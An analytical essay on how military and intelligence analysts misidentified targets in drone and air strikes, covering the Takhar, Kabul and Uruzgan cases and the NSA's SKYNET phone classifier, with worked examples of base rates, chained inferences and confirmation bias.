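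The combined evidence that the military killed the wrong man is very strong, but how the mistake happened is less clear. Clark told Grey and Edge that she did not know whether the analysts had mixed up names or phone numbers. Her later article, *Afghanistan Targeted Killing Victims Family Takes UK Govt To Court*, describes a mix-up of phone numbers. Confusion over names could also have contributed. The day after the strike, CJR's article suggested that intelligence personnel could easily turn "Amanullah" into "Amin".

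Habib Rahman, a bank worker who lost five relatives in the strike, sued in London over a British police agency's alleged role in compiling the military's target list. The judge accepted the agency's denial and dismissed the claim for lack of evidence, Clark reports in *The Takhar Case*. The ruling did not address the identity of the man in the car.

### What anyone could have looked up

Amanullah lived openly in Kabul, where he was learning English and computing and part-owned a pharmacy, according to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*. Clark had met him in 2008. When he returned to Takhar for the campaign, he received a public welcome, as Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing* recounts from her report. Clark told Grey and Edge that he was often in the media, and Afghan police had escorted the campaign workers for part of their journey.

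Knowing that a prominent man called Zabet Amanullah existed would not have disproved the alias by itself, because Amin could have borrowed an acquaintance's name. But it would have given the analysts a reason to ask whether the man on the phone was Amanullah himself. The campaign would then have explained why he was travelling around Takhar in a convoy. The most damaging evidence was in his passport, where stamps put him in India for medical treatment when the military believed its target was running operations in northern Afghanistan. The stamps were not public, but an analyst who knew that Amanullah existed could have asked about his travels.

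Even the man's habit of calling himself Amanullah would have been evidence that he was not Amin, if the analysts had known who owned the card. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Amin has taken over the card, which leaves a 10% chance that its owner still has it. She then learns that the owner is called Zabet Amanullah, the name the man on the phone gives. The owner would almost certainly give that name. Amin might too, but he could have chosen any name, so suppose there is one chance in three that he would choose this one. Her odds that the man is Amin then fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and her confidence from 90% to 75%. If there is only one chance in twenty that Amin would choose the owner's name, her confidence falls to 31%.

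Yet the analysts never investigated Amanullah's biography, and the alias theory probably helps explain why. If Zabet Amanullah is just a name Amin uses, there is no such man to look up, and everything the phone's user does goes into Amin's file. Clark's own explanation is that the unit relied heavily on intercepted signals and had virtually no human intelligence (information from people on the ground).

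The pace of operations may also have contributed to the error, though nobody has shown that it did. Major General John Nicholson told Grey and Edge that the forces had carried out about 3,000 operations in 90 days, or more than 30 a day. However, six months of tracking would have left plenty of time to look up a name.

A military also has reasons to be careful about asking local people. Provincial officials might warn the target, and a rival might lie to get someone killed. Nader Nadery of Afghanistan's human rights commission said he had sometimes confronted NATO with families' accounts, then seen information that showed he had been naive. But Clark thought election coverage on national television could have revealed the mistake, and watching it would not have warned anyone.

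### Targeting the telephones

When Clark pressed the unit about the real Zabet Amanullah, a senior officer replied that they were "not tracking the names" but "targeting the telephones". The unit insisted it had irrefutable technical evidence that the two men were the same person.

Preferring phones to names makes some sense. Thousands of people may share a name, and its spelling varies between reports, whereas a phone number is unique and software can match it without error. The officer's method is better than a search by name for locating a phone. NSA staff also counted selectors, such as phone numbers, rather than people when they measured the test sets in *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a set of leaked slides.

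The force could lawfully attack Amin because of what he did in the insurgency, not because of a phone number, so somebody still had to show that the man holding the phone was Amin. The unit may well have had irrefutable evidence that a certain SIM card was in a certain car. If it treated that evidence as proof of who the passenger was, it was relying too much on its tools, however accurately they located the card. A name would have been useful here because it leads to information that phone records do not contain, such as a man's relatives, past and job.

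The other men in the convoy were not on the list. ISAF and the unit still regarded the nine other deaths as legally justified, according to an extract from Clark's report in *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011). Clark asked for legal clarification of whether being close to a listed target was enough for a civilian to be assumed a combatant. If so, one mistake about a SIM card made everyone in the car an assumed combatant.

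### Four steps that each look safe

The identification in Takhar was a chain of inferences, each dependent on the earlier ones. The table gives each step an invented but fairly high 90% chance of being right, assuming the earlier steps are.

| Inference | Chance that this step is right | Chance that every step so far is right |
|---|---|---|
| The detainee's relative is the deputy shadow governor | 90% | 90% |
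| The analysts have found a phone he uses | 90% | 81% |
| He has taken over a SIM card from one of the people he phoned | 90% | 73% |
| He is the man now carrying that card in the convoy | 90% | 66% |

The last figure is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. A commander who approved 100 strikes on such evidence could expect all four steps to be right in about 66 of them. The multiplication works even if the steps aren't independent, because each 90% assumes that the earlier steps are right. For a 90% chance that all four steps are right, each would have to be about 97.4% likely.

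An analyst could easily miss this because she meets the steps one at a time, perhaps weeks apart, and records each one as a fact once she accepts it. By the time she considers the convoy, the phone is listed in the file as "Amin's phone". The colleague who takes over the next shift sees only the last inference and reasonably judges it to be 90% likely.

The multiplication applies when each step depends only on the one before, but in real cases some evidence can bypass several steps. If the analysts had a reliable recording of Amin's voice and it matched the man now using the Kabul card, it would no longer matter much how they had found the card. A mismatch would be just as informative.

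A reviewer needs to find the weakest step, because improving the others achieves little. If three steps are each 97% likely to be right and a fourth is 60% likely, the whole chain is about 55% likely to be right. Raising the three strong steps to 99% brings the chain to only 58%, while raising the weak one to 90% brings it to 82%.

A reviewer can begin by writing each inference as a separate sentence and listing the evidence for it alone. In Takhar, the detainee's information supported Amin's role, and the aerial surveillance supported the location of the car. The family member's confirmation probably belongs with the detainee's information, and would strengthen it only if it came from a different relative, because corroboration requires a source with independent errors. The "multiple forms of intelligence" may thus have supported the beginning and end of the chain but provided very little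 support for the transfer of the SIM card. The unit may have had unpublished technical grounds for believing in the transfer, and a reviewer should have asked to see them.

For each sentence, she can then ask what the records would look like if it were false. If the card had never changed hands, the man on the phone would give the owner's name and keep calling the owner's family and friends. If it had changed hands, many of the phone's regular contacts and its usual overnight location should have changed at about the same time. An analyst who claims the card changed hands should be able to give an approximate date and show that change. If the records would look much the same either way, the step rests on little more than an assumption.

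Some of the evidence a reviewer needs will not be in the target folder. A reviewer who read the whole folder on Amin could have found every entry consistent, because the analysts had filed Zabet Amanullah's calls and journeys under Amin's name. To discover the mistake, she would have had to look up Amanullah outside the folder.

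## Reading a suspicion score

A program called a classifier compares everybody's records with a few examples of the people sought, then gives each phone a suspicion score for how closely it matches them. The score can single out a phone with no recorded tie to any suspect, whereas a contact chain starts from a known number. The analysts in Takhar, for example, started from a detainee's relative.

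The most detailed public example is the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. They describe a search for people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The team used the phone records of a handful of known couriers to look for other phones used in similar ways. It scored about 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

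### How SKYNET scored a phone

Phone companies' records show which mast a phone used and when, and so roughly where it travelled. A companion set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists habits that NSA programs looked for in these records. Some concern travel, such as journeys between Peshawar and Lahore, overnight trips and visits to airports. Others concern phone use, such as taking incoming calls only, swapping SIM cards or handsets, and often switching the phone off. All of these have innocent explanations. For example, a lorry driver may make the same journey every week, and a man who can't afford credit may receive calls without making any.

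The courier experiment used 80 such measurements, which engineers call features. The team first averaged the known couriers' features into one typical courier and scored each phone by its closeness to that average. This method worked badly, flagging 20% of all other phones when set to find half the couriers. A version that used only the features labelled "outgoing" flagged 43%, while random guessing would flag 50%.

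The team then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to classify a phone as a courier's or not. The questions might be whether the phone used more than 40 masts in a week and, if so, whether it made fewer than three calls a day. The software chooses questions that separate the couriers in its examples from everyone else. It builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples and chooses each question from a random subset of the features, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest's score is usually the share of trees that classify the phone as a courier's. A score of 0.8 then means that 80% of the trees did so, not that the phone has an 80% chance of belonging to a courier.

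The team tested the forest on seven courier selectors, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. It hid each one in turn, trained the forest on the other six and on 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani selectors that the team assumed were innocent, and checked how highly the hidden one scored. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of the innocent selectors.

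The team then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and added mobile numbers from those reports to the training examples. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

### From error rates to precision

A program's false alarm rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags. This can be very different from the share of flagged people who are innocent, which is what an analyst needs to know. An analyst who confuses the two might see a false alarm rate of 0.008% and conclude that a flagged phone has only a 0.008% chance of belonging to someone innocent.

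To get from one to the other, she also needs the miss rate (the share of couriers the program fails to flag) and the base rate (the share of the population who are couriers). These three rates determine the program's precision, the share of flagged people who are couriers.

Suppose the population contains *N* phones, with a base rate *b*, a miss rate *m* and a false alarm rate *f*. The program correctly flags *N* × *b* × (1 − *m*) phones and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels out:

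precision = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Couriers are so rare that nearly all 55 million phones belong to innocent people. A false alarm rate of 0.18% therefore produces about 99,000 wrong flags, and a rate of 0.008% produces about 4,400. The number of correct flags depends on the number of couriers, which isn't in the slides. The table shows results for three guesses, assuming that each courier has one phone and that half the couriers are missed.

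| Couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% false alarms | Precision at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

With the better program and 100 couriers, about 89 of every 90 flagged phones belong to someone else. With 10,000 couriers, slightly more than half of the phones the same program flags belong to couriers. An analyst who doesn't know the base rate can't tell which case she is in, even if someone has carefully measured the other two rates. The same is true of any such score, including those the Israeli program Lavender gave to people in Gaza.

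She can reach the same answer by working with odds. The program flags 50% of couriers' phones and 0.008% of others, so a flag multiplies the odds that a phone is a courier's by 6,250. That is very strong evidence by most standards, but if there are 100 couriers, the starting odds are about 1 to 550,000, and a flag raises them to only about 1 to 88.

The figure of 99,000 false positives applies only to the 0.18% rate. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* pairs them correctly, but an article on ZNetwork gives the figure without a rate. Using it with the later 0.008% rate overstates the errors more than twentyfold.

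Both counts assume that the NSA set the threshold to catch half the couriers and treated every phone above it as a hit, so neither is the number of people it suspected. The slides instead cover the 100 and the 500 highest scorers. A shorter list may well be more precise, but it also misses more couriers, and the slides contain no estimate of how many couriers were in the top 500.

### What seven examples can establish

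Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method. He objected that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and that its validation was inadequate.

The shortage of examples makes the error rates unreliable. With seven test cases, the program can miss three (43%) or four (57%), but not exactly half. If it finds four, standard statistical methods give a range of about 18% to 90% for the share of all couriers it would find, even if the seven were a random sample. The lower false alarm rate also depends on only eight phones, which is 0.008% of 100,000.

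Coincidences are also likely when a program has 80 features and only six couriers to learn from. Suppose each feature is a yes-or-no question that divides the population in half. The chance that six unrelated people all give the same answer to one question is 1 in 32, so with 80 independent questions they would agree on two or three, on average, by chance. A program can easily treat such a coincidence as typical of couriers. Testing it on a hidden seventh courier guards against this to some extent, but that courier might happen to give the same answers too.

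The seven were probably not a random sample either. An agency knows about the couriers it has caught or identified, who may be the careless ones. The seven may also have worked together. If they all served the same few leaders on the same roads, hiding one and finding him using the other six shows that the program can find a known courier's colleague. A courier in another province who rarely carries a phone is much harder to find. The seven selectors may not even have belonged to seven people. If one man used two of the SIM cards, the program could have found him on one by learning his habits from the other.

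The additional examples have a different weakness. The team kept only those numbers from the "courier" reports whose travel patterns looked "interesting". The program therefore links couriers with such travel partly because analysts selected the phones for it. Some of the numbers may also belong to a courier's relatives rather than to a courier.

Popular Science reported that Ball also told the technology site Ars Technica that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had tested the program on the same records it used for training. The slides show that the team left each courier out of the training data before testing on him, but not whether it used the same 100,000 random phones for both training and testing. If it did, those phones were already labeled innocent in the training data, and the low false alarm rate would partly reflect memorization.

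If there are 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones, assuming that everyone in a random sample of 100,000 was innocent should have mislabeled only about two couriers.

Another of the team's measures, the mean reciprocal rank, worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when the team added the new examples. This is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's position on the list, so a courier in tenth place contributes 1/10. Even in the first version, none of the seven couriers came first, since a single first place would have brought the average to at least 1/7. The closing slide combines a rank of about 1/10 from the first version with the 0.008% false alarm rate from the second, though neither version achieved both.

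### The sevenfold improvement

The NSA team also ran the program on all 55 million phones. This was a better test in one respect, because nearly all of these phones had not been used in training. But nobody knew which of them belonged to couriers, so the team counted how many of the highest-scoring phones were "tasked", meaning already under the agency's surveillance.

The slides' claim of a sevenfold improvement over random performance for the first version of the forest rests on a single phone. A random list of 100 phones would contain 0.13 tasked ones on average, and the program's top 100 contained one, which is about 7.7 times as many. A random list would contain at least one tasked phone about 12% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the program was doing anything useful.

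The longer list is better evidence. The program's top 500 contained five tasked phones, which is also nearly eight times the 0.64 expected by chance. A result like that would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries. The second version had six in the top 100, which the slides describe as a 46-fold improvement, and 21 in the top 500, which is 33 times the chance figure. So the program was almost certainly doing better than chance.

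It is less clear what the program was finding, because tasked phones needn't belong to couriers. The visible part of the list includes supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist", according to The Intercept (2015). An agency may also choose whom to watch partly by the same travel habits that the program scores highly, in which case the program and the agency's choices would agree even where both were wrong. And if the team left its training phones among the 55 million, some of the 21 could be phones it had trained the program to recognise.

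The slides present the 21 tasked phones as a sign that the team was "on the right track". That is a reasonable conclusion for a research project, and the closing slide labels the results preliminary. But the other 479 of the 500 phones were not tasked, and the test does not show how many of their owners were couriers.

### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide shows the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It names the user as "PROB" (presumably "probably") Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera". Zaidan was the network's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received recorded messages from him for broadcast. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

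A reporter who covers al-Qaeda travels to the places where its members live, phones people who know them and may arrange meetings discreetly. *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2015) noted that reporters in Pakistan routinely interview militants. The program may therefore have measured Zaidan's behaviour quite accurately, but call records don't show whether a man is taking a message to bin Laden's followers or asking them for an interview.

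The slide lists Zaidan's number in the US government's database of suspected terrorists, so some agency apparently already had a file on him, and SKYNET probably did not create the accusation. The slide includes no evidence for the label, and the NSA declined to explain it. An analyst could see the file and the high score as two sources in agreement, but both would stem from his reporting if the file was also based on his contacts with al-Qaeda.

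The United States already had some useful evidence. Its forces had captured bin Laden's letters in May 2011, a year before the date on the slides. In a letter from August 2010, quoted by The Intercept, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a planned documentary and to offer any other suggestions indirectly. He also said he did not want Zaidan to interview his family. He seems to have been handling a journalist whose film he hoped to influence, since he would have had little reason to be indirect with a member of his own organisation. The letters don't settle the question, but they deal with what Zaidan was doing, which his phone records could not show.

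Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued the US government in March 2017. Both believed they were on a list of people the government had approved for killing. In June 2018 a district court dismissed Zaidan's claims for lack of standing, because he had not plausibly shown an injury the court could consider. The court accepted for the purposes of the ruling that SKYNET had flagged him, but found nothing linking a SKYNET list to a kill list. He did not appeal. In August 2026 he was working as a media adviser to the Syrian president, as Eyon (2026) reported in *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency's relaunch*.

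Kareem's case lasted longer because he said that five air strikes had narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016. The district court let some of his claims proceed, then dismissed them in 2019 after the government argued that the case would expose state secrets. In *Kareem v. Haspel* (Henderson, 2021), an appeals court ordered dismissal on a different ground, that many forces were bombing those parts of Syria and Kareem had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* (2021), and no court examined whether the score or the label was right.

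### A lead or a verdict

Defenders of programs like SKYNET reply that Ball was criticising a use nobody has shown to exist. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that such a program was more likely to be advisory, with human analysts making the final decisions. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also considers it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets alone. The companion slides support this view, since they list the courier models as one method among several and include a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports.

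No public evidence ties SKYNET to any particular strike, as the defenders say. Hayden, the former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but metadata covers many kinds of evidence, including the location of a phone whose owner analysts have identified by other means. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used SKYNET's results.

Calling a score a lead does not determine how much it influences the people who receive it. Suppose there are 100 couriers and the analyst correctly gives a flagged phone odds of 1 to 88 of being a courier's. She then finds independent evidence that multiplies those odds by nine. They rise to 9 to 88, a probability of about 9%. A second independent item of the same strength raises the probability to about 48%, still slightly below even. If she had started out believing that the program is hardly ever wrong, she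 would probably have stopped checking after the first item.

Just Security adds that even actual membership of a suspect network is not enough to make someone a lawful target. That depends largely on what the person does. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, though the Pentagon's law of war manual at the time rejected that presumption. A score that is right one time in ten leaves doubt, but the commander may never learn how often the score is right if the folder contains only the word "courier".

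### The argument over data mining

Years before the slides leaked, American specialists were arguing over whether such a program could work. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an IBM scientist, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, distinguished between two ways of searching records. Subject-based analysis follows links from a known suspect, as contact chaining does. Pattern-based analysis, which they also called predictive data mining, searches a large body of records for statistical signs of guilt. They supported the first and thought the second wasted money and investigators' time.

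Jonas and Harper argued that terrorism is too rare to provide the examples that a predictive model needs. Retailers have millions of purchases to learn from, yet data mining improves the response to their mailings by only a few percentage points. They also pointed out that investigators could have found al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar, the two September 11 hijackers with whom Krebs began his map, without new technology. Both had obtained California driving licences in their real names, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego telephone directory. When the FBI finally started looking for al-Mihdhar in August 2001, it gave the job to one agent, marked it routine and allowed 30 days.

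Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, answered them before the Senate a month later. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), he said that their marketing example ignored base rates. If 2.5% of all households would respond to an advertisement and 5% of the selected ones do, the selection has doubled the response rate, even though 95% of the selected households don't respond. The ratio of the second rate to the first is called lift. Taipale argued that any appreciable lift helps an agency use its analysts better.

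Lift is the right measure for deciding where analysts should look first, but its size matters. If one phone in 550,000 belongs to a courier, doubling the odds still leaves about 275,000 phones to check for each courier. SKYNET's reported lift was roughly 6,000. If checking a flagged phone took an hour, finding each courier would take about 89 hours with 100 couriers in the population and about 10 hours with 1,000. An intelligence agency would readily spend that time. The same figures mean that most flagged people are innocent, so even when a program is excellent at producing leads, its flags can be terrible evidence for an attack.

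Taipale argued that although attacks are rare, analysts can look for the more common activities that lead up to them, such as identity theft, money transfers and training. Couriers are a good example because they make repeated journeys, while an attack happens once. But the NSA still had only seven known selectors to work from, so looking for a more frequent activity did not remove the problem Jonas and Harper had raised.

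Like the critics, Taipale wanted agencies to use data mining only to decide whom to investigate further, never as proof of guilt or as an automatic trigger for serious consequences.

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) took a position closer to that of Jonas and Harper. It found data mining useful against consumer fraud but less so against terrorism, because little is known about which patterns indicate terrorist activity. The council's committee concluded that automatically identifying terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" (quoted in The Noisy Channel, 2008). Reason (2009) reported that the committee objected mainly to scanning the general population, not to analysing data on particular suspects.

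The Noisy Channel replied that every data mining method produces false positives and should be judged by whether it does better than the alternatives. This is a fair test, but outsiders have rarely been able to apply it. Harper (2007), in written answers on *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, told the Senate that secrecy made it difficult to find out which programs used data mining, let alone whether they worked. The SKYNET slides compare the forest with random selection and with the team's earlier method, but not with a skilled analyst who spends the same hours following known suspects.

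A better algorithm could reduce the false alarms, but an agency would struggle to prove that it had reduced them enough. A program that caught half of 100 couriers among 55 million phones could wrongly flag only five or six phones, or about one in ten million, if 90% of its flags were to be correct. A test on 100,000 innocent phones could not confirm this rate, because a program with ten times as many false alarms would probably flag none of them either.

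## Judging behaviour seen on surveillance video

After a tip or a phone leads analysts to a person, house or car, they often send a drone to watch. They then try to infer a man's purpose from where he drives and stops, what he carries and whom he meets. They might suspect that a driver who doubles back is checking for pursuers, or that men who lift a box slowly are afraid of what is inside.

Analysts can compare a man's behaviour with his own pattern of life if they have weeks of video, but if they have only a few hours, they can compare it only with their idea of what people normally do.

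A signature strike is an attack on people whose names the attackers don't know but whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with fighters. The CIA carried out many such strikes in Pakistan. The New York Times reported in 2012 that some State Department officials thought the agency's criteria were too lax. Sceptics said that men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be bomb-makers but might also be farmers. Without a name, analysts also can't check for a mistake by looking the person up, as the analysts in Takhar could have done with Zabet Amanullah.

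### Fighters and their neighbours

Behaviour is evidence that a man is a fighter only if fighters are more likely to behave that way than their neighbours are. Suppose that in one week of the sowing season, 60% of bomb-makers and 30% of farmers load fertiliser onto a truck. Seeing a man do this doubles the odds that he makes bombs. If one man in 500 in the district is a bomb-maker, the chance that this man is one rises to about one in 250. An analyst who asks only whether the behaviour fits a bomb-maker ignores the 30% of farmers who do the same thing.

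Once an analyst suspects someone, almost anything he does will fit the suspicion. Ordinary acts such as visiting relatives, carrying shopping or shutting a gate do not clear him, because fighters do these things too. The analyst can interpret a direct drive towards a base as an approach, and a roundabout route as an attempt to avoid surveillance.

Small misjudgements compound quickly. Suppose a man does ten things in a day that are as likely for a neighbour as for a fighter. Each should get a weight of 1, which leaves the odds that he is a fighter unchanged. If the analyst gives each a weight of 1.5, she multiplies those odds by about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power), turning odds of 1 to 58 into an even chance. Longer surveillance gives her more ordinary acts to misread, so she can grow more confident without any new evidence that he is a fighter.

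Analysts could follow a randomly chosen car for eight hours to get some idea of how many bags, stops and closed gates an ordinary day contains.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at the airport. Three days later an American drone killed ten civilians in the courtyard of a house.

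General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, explained the decision in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of them conflicting. One of the most frequent details was a white Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence indicated that ISIS-K planners were using a particular compound, and as many as six drones watched it.

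At 8:52 that morning, a white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for an American aid group, stopped there. The table combines McKenzie's timeline, later reporting and 66 pages of Central Command's investigation. The New York Times obtained those pages by suing, and Khan (2023) describes them in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*.

| Time | What the video showed | How the military read it | What was happening |
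|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The car stops at the compound and a man hands over a bag | A visit to an ISIS-K safe house | Ahmadi is picking up a laptop at his boss's home |
| 9:05 to 9:35 | The car collects another man with a bag and drives to a second compound | The team apparently did not know what this building was | Colleagues are riding to the aid group's office |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load heavy items into the boot | Explosives | Ahmadi is taking water home |
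| All day | The car makes many stops | An "erratic route" to avoid security cameras | Ahmadi is driving colleagues to and from work |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a walled courtyard, a man shuts the gate and someone runs | A staging site and an accomplice | Ahmadi is arriving home |

The first mistake came before any of these readings. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a second investigation. He had no reason to question the intelligence itself, but thought the military had probably gone wrong in matching it to a specific house and car, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The day after the strike, ISIS-K did fire rockets at the airport from a white Toyota. McKenzie first said they came from the compound, then from near it. The released pages put the launch about 200 metres away, and many Kabul homes lie within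 that distance of the compound.

The tip about the car may thus have been right. According to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), Said told reporters that the drones had never tracked the Corolla the military was looking for. But the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan. If Kabul had 300,000 cars and a tenth were white Corollas, 30,000 would fit the description. Without the link to the compound, there was little reason to choose Ahmadi's.

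The number of reports also made coincidences likely. If 60 reports arrived evenly over 36 hours, about 13 would have come in during the eight hours of tracking, and the car spent much of that time stopping, loading or unloading. Intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies arrived at about the time three men unloaded bags and jugs from the car, which must have seemed like strong confirmation. The handover of the bag had a similar effect. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, it matched intelligence about how ISIS-K had carried out the airport bombing.

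Some of what the analysts knew should have made them less confident. They had seen jugs come out of the car that morning, which suggested a harmless explanation for the heavy items that went in later. The car had stopped at a checkpoint run by the Taliban, who were ISIS-K's enemies. One person interviewed for the investigation said new intelligence before the strike indicated the attack would not come until the next day, but the team was afraid of losing the car.

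The missile hit at 16:53. The strike team had reported two adult men at the scene. Said's investigators reviewed the video and found a child visible two minutes before the launch, though Said told Stars and Stripes (2021) and other reporters that the child was "100% not obvious". Nine seconds before the launch, two children and four adults were visible, according to Just Security. A CIA drone had also filmed children, but the agency's analysts were not sitting with the strike team and their information did not arrive in time.

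The dead were Ahmadi, his 20-year-old son Zamir, his cousin Naser and seven children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021) lists their names, among them Hayat, aged two, and Malika, aged three.

McKenzie said that "this was not a rushed strike", because the team had followed the car for eight hours. He also said there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. In eight hours the analysts saw many ordinary acts that they could misread, but they didn't have enough time to learn that Ahmadi drove his colleagues to work.

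The military's best defence is that another bomb at the airport could have killed nearly 200 people. A commander facing that danger may reasonably act on less certainty than usual. But the danger didn't make a water jug stronger evidence of a bomb, and the commander had other ways to protect people. The airport had closed its gates during the threat, and the car was parked three kilometres away.

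### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

The released pages from Kabul contain little of what the observers said to one another, but the record of an earlier strike in Uruzgan, a province in southern Afghanistan, contains much more. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, part of an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, draws on the declassified investigation by Major General Timothy McHale.

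Before dawn, helicopters landed a US Special Forces team and about 50 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod to search for a bomb factory. The force intercepted radio messages calling Taliban fighters to gather for an attack. An aircraft then found three vehicles five or six kilometres away. An airman on the ground, who relayed messages between the team's commander and the aircraft, immediately replied that "those vehicles are bad".

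The intercepts were a good reason to watch the vehicles, but the only visible sign of hostility was that they were heading roughly towards Khod. The airman and the pilot of a Predator drone began calling this "tactical" movement, and tactical manoeuvring was one of the conditions for striking first. The pilot later told McHale that he meant movement unlike the "random manner" he expected of normal civilians, though civilians who are driving somewhere don't usually move at random either.

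The Predator's crew sat at an Air Force base in Nevada. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew their observations by text chat. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes what happened to those messages.

At 5:34 the screeners reported a possible weapon, and the pilot quickly passed the report on. At 5:36 they reported at least one child near a vehicle. The sensor operator, who controlled the camera, doubted that children would be out at that hour, then conceded, "Maybe a teenager". At 5:38 the screeners reported two children. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles, and told the airman on the ground about a "possible rifle" and "two possible children".

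At 5:40 the screeners reported that a man had helped a child into a vehicle. The crew thought they saw a struggle, perhaps at the same moment. A minute later, without consulting the screeners, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields". This made the children evidence that the passengers were fighters, when five minutes earlier they had been a reason to doubt it.

Doubts about the weapons disappeared too. At 5:36, two minutes after the screeners reported one possible weapon, the special operations headquarters in Kandahar logged a positive identification of 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. The ground commander had asked for more aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews who answered believed troops were already in a fight. Their lieutenant described trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban. An inexperienced officer monitoring the operation from Kandahar saw no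 need to wake his superiors.

The crew also treated the absence of evidence as evidence. When they couldn't see weapons, they assumed the men were hiding them under their clothes. But if seeing a weapon makes an attack more likely, seeing none must make it less likely. Suppose the camera would show weapons in 80% of Taliban convoys and 20% of civilian ones. Seeing a weapon would then multiply the odds of a Taliban convoy by four, and seeing none would divide them by four. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, as devout Muslims do everywhere, the crew took this as another sign that they were Taliban.

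American helicopters then fired missiles at the vehicles, whose passengers were civilians. Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reported 23 dead and 12 wounded. McHale found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force, according to CTV News. According to the official summary on DVIDS, command posts were also to blame because they failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat.

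### Biased observers and overrated video

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of Said's findings, attributes the Kabul deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias also explains much of what happened in Uruzgan. People watching the video interpreted bags, jugs and a child getting into a car as explosives and human shields. Neither public record mentions software that labelled the vehicles as hostile, so there is no evidence of automation bias in either case.

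Showing the same video to people with different expectations can help separate an observer's bias from a fault in the video. Uruzgan came close to this experiment. The screeners and the crew watched the same feed, and the screeners repeatedly reported children. The picture was therefore clear enough to suggest that children might be present, and the crew's expectations probably explain much of the difference in how the two groups interpreted it. The comparison is imperfect because the crew also had to fly the drone and talk to the troops.

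In Kabul, the strike team also seems to have relied too much on the video itself, treating the operators' failure to notice civilians as good evidence that there were none. Suppose there is an 80% chance that children are in a family's courtyard at five in the afternoon, and that operators notice them 40% of the time when they are there. Seeing none lowers the chance only to about 71%. To bring it below 5%, the operators would have to notice children who were there about 99% of the time. According to Said, someone had to be looking for the child to see it.

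The crew in Uruzgan gave too much weight to the screeners' agreement with them. After the screeners reported another weapon, the pilot said he would make a radio call, then look at the chat and find that "they will have said the same thing". A second group of observers can catch the first group's mistakes, but a blurred shape could mislead both groups here because they were watching the same infrared video, which had a narrow field of view.

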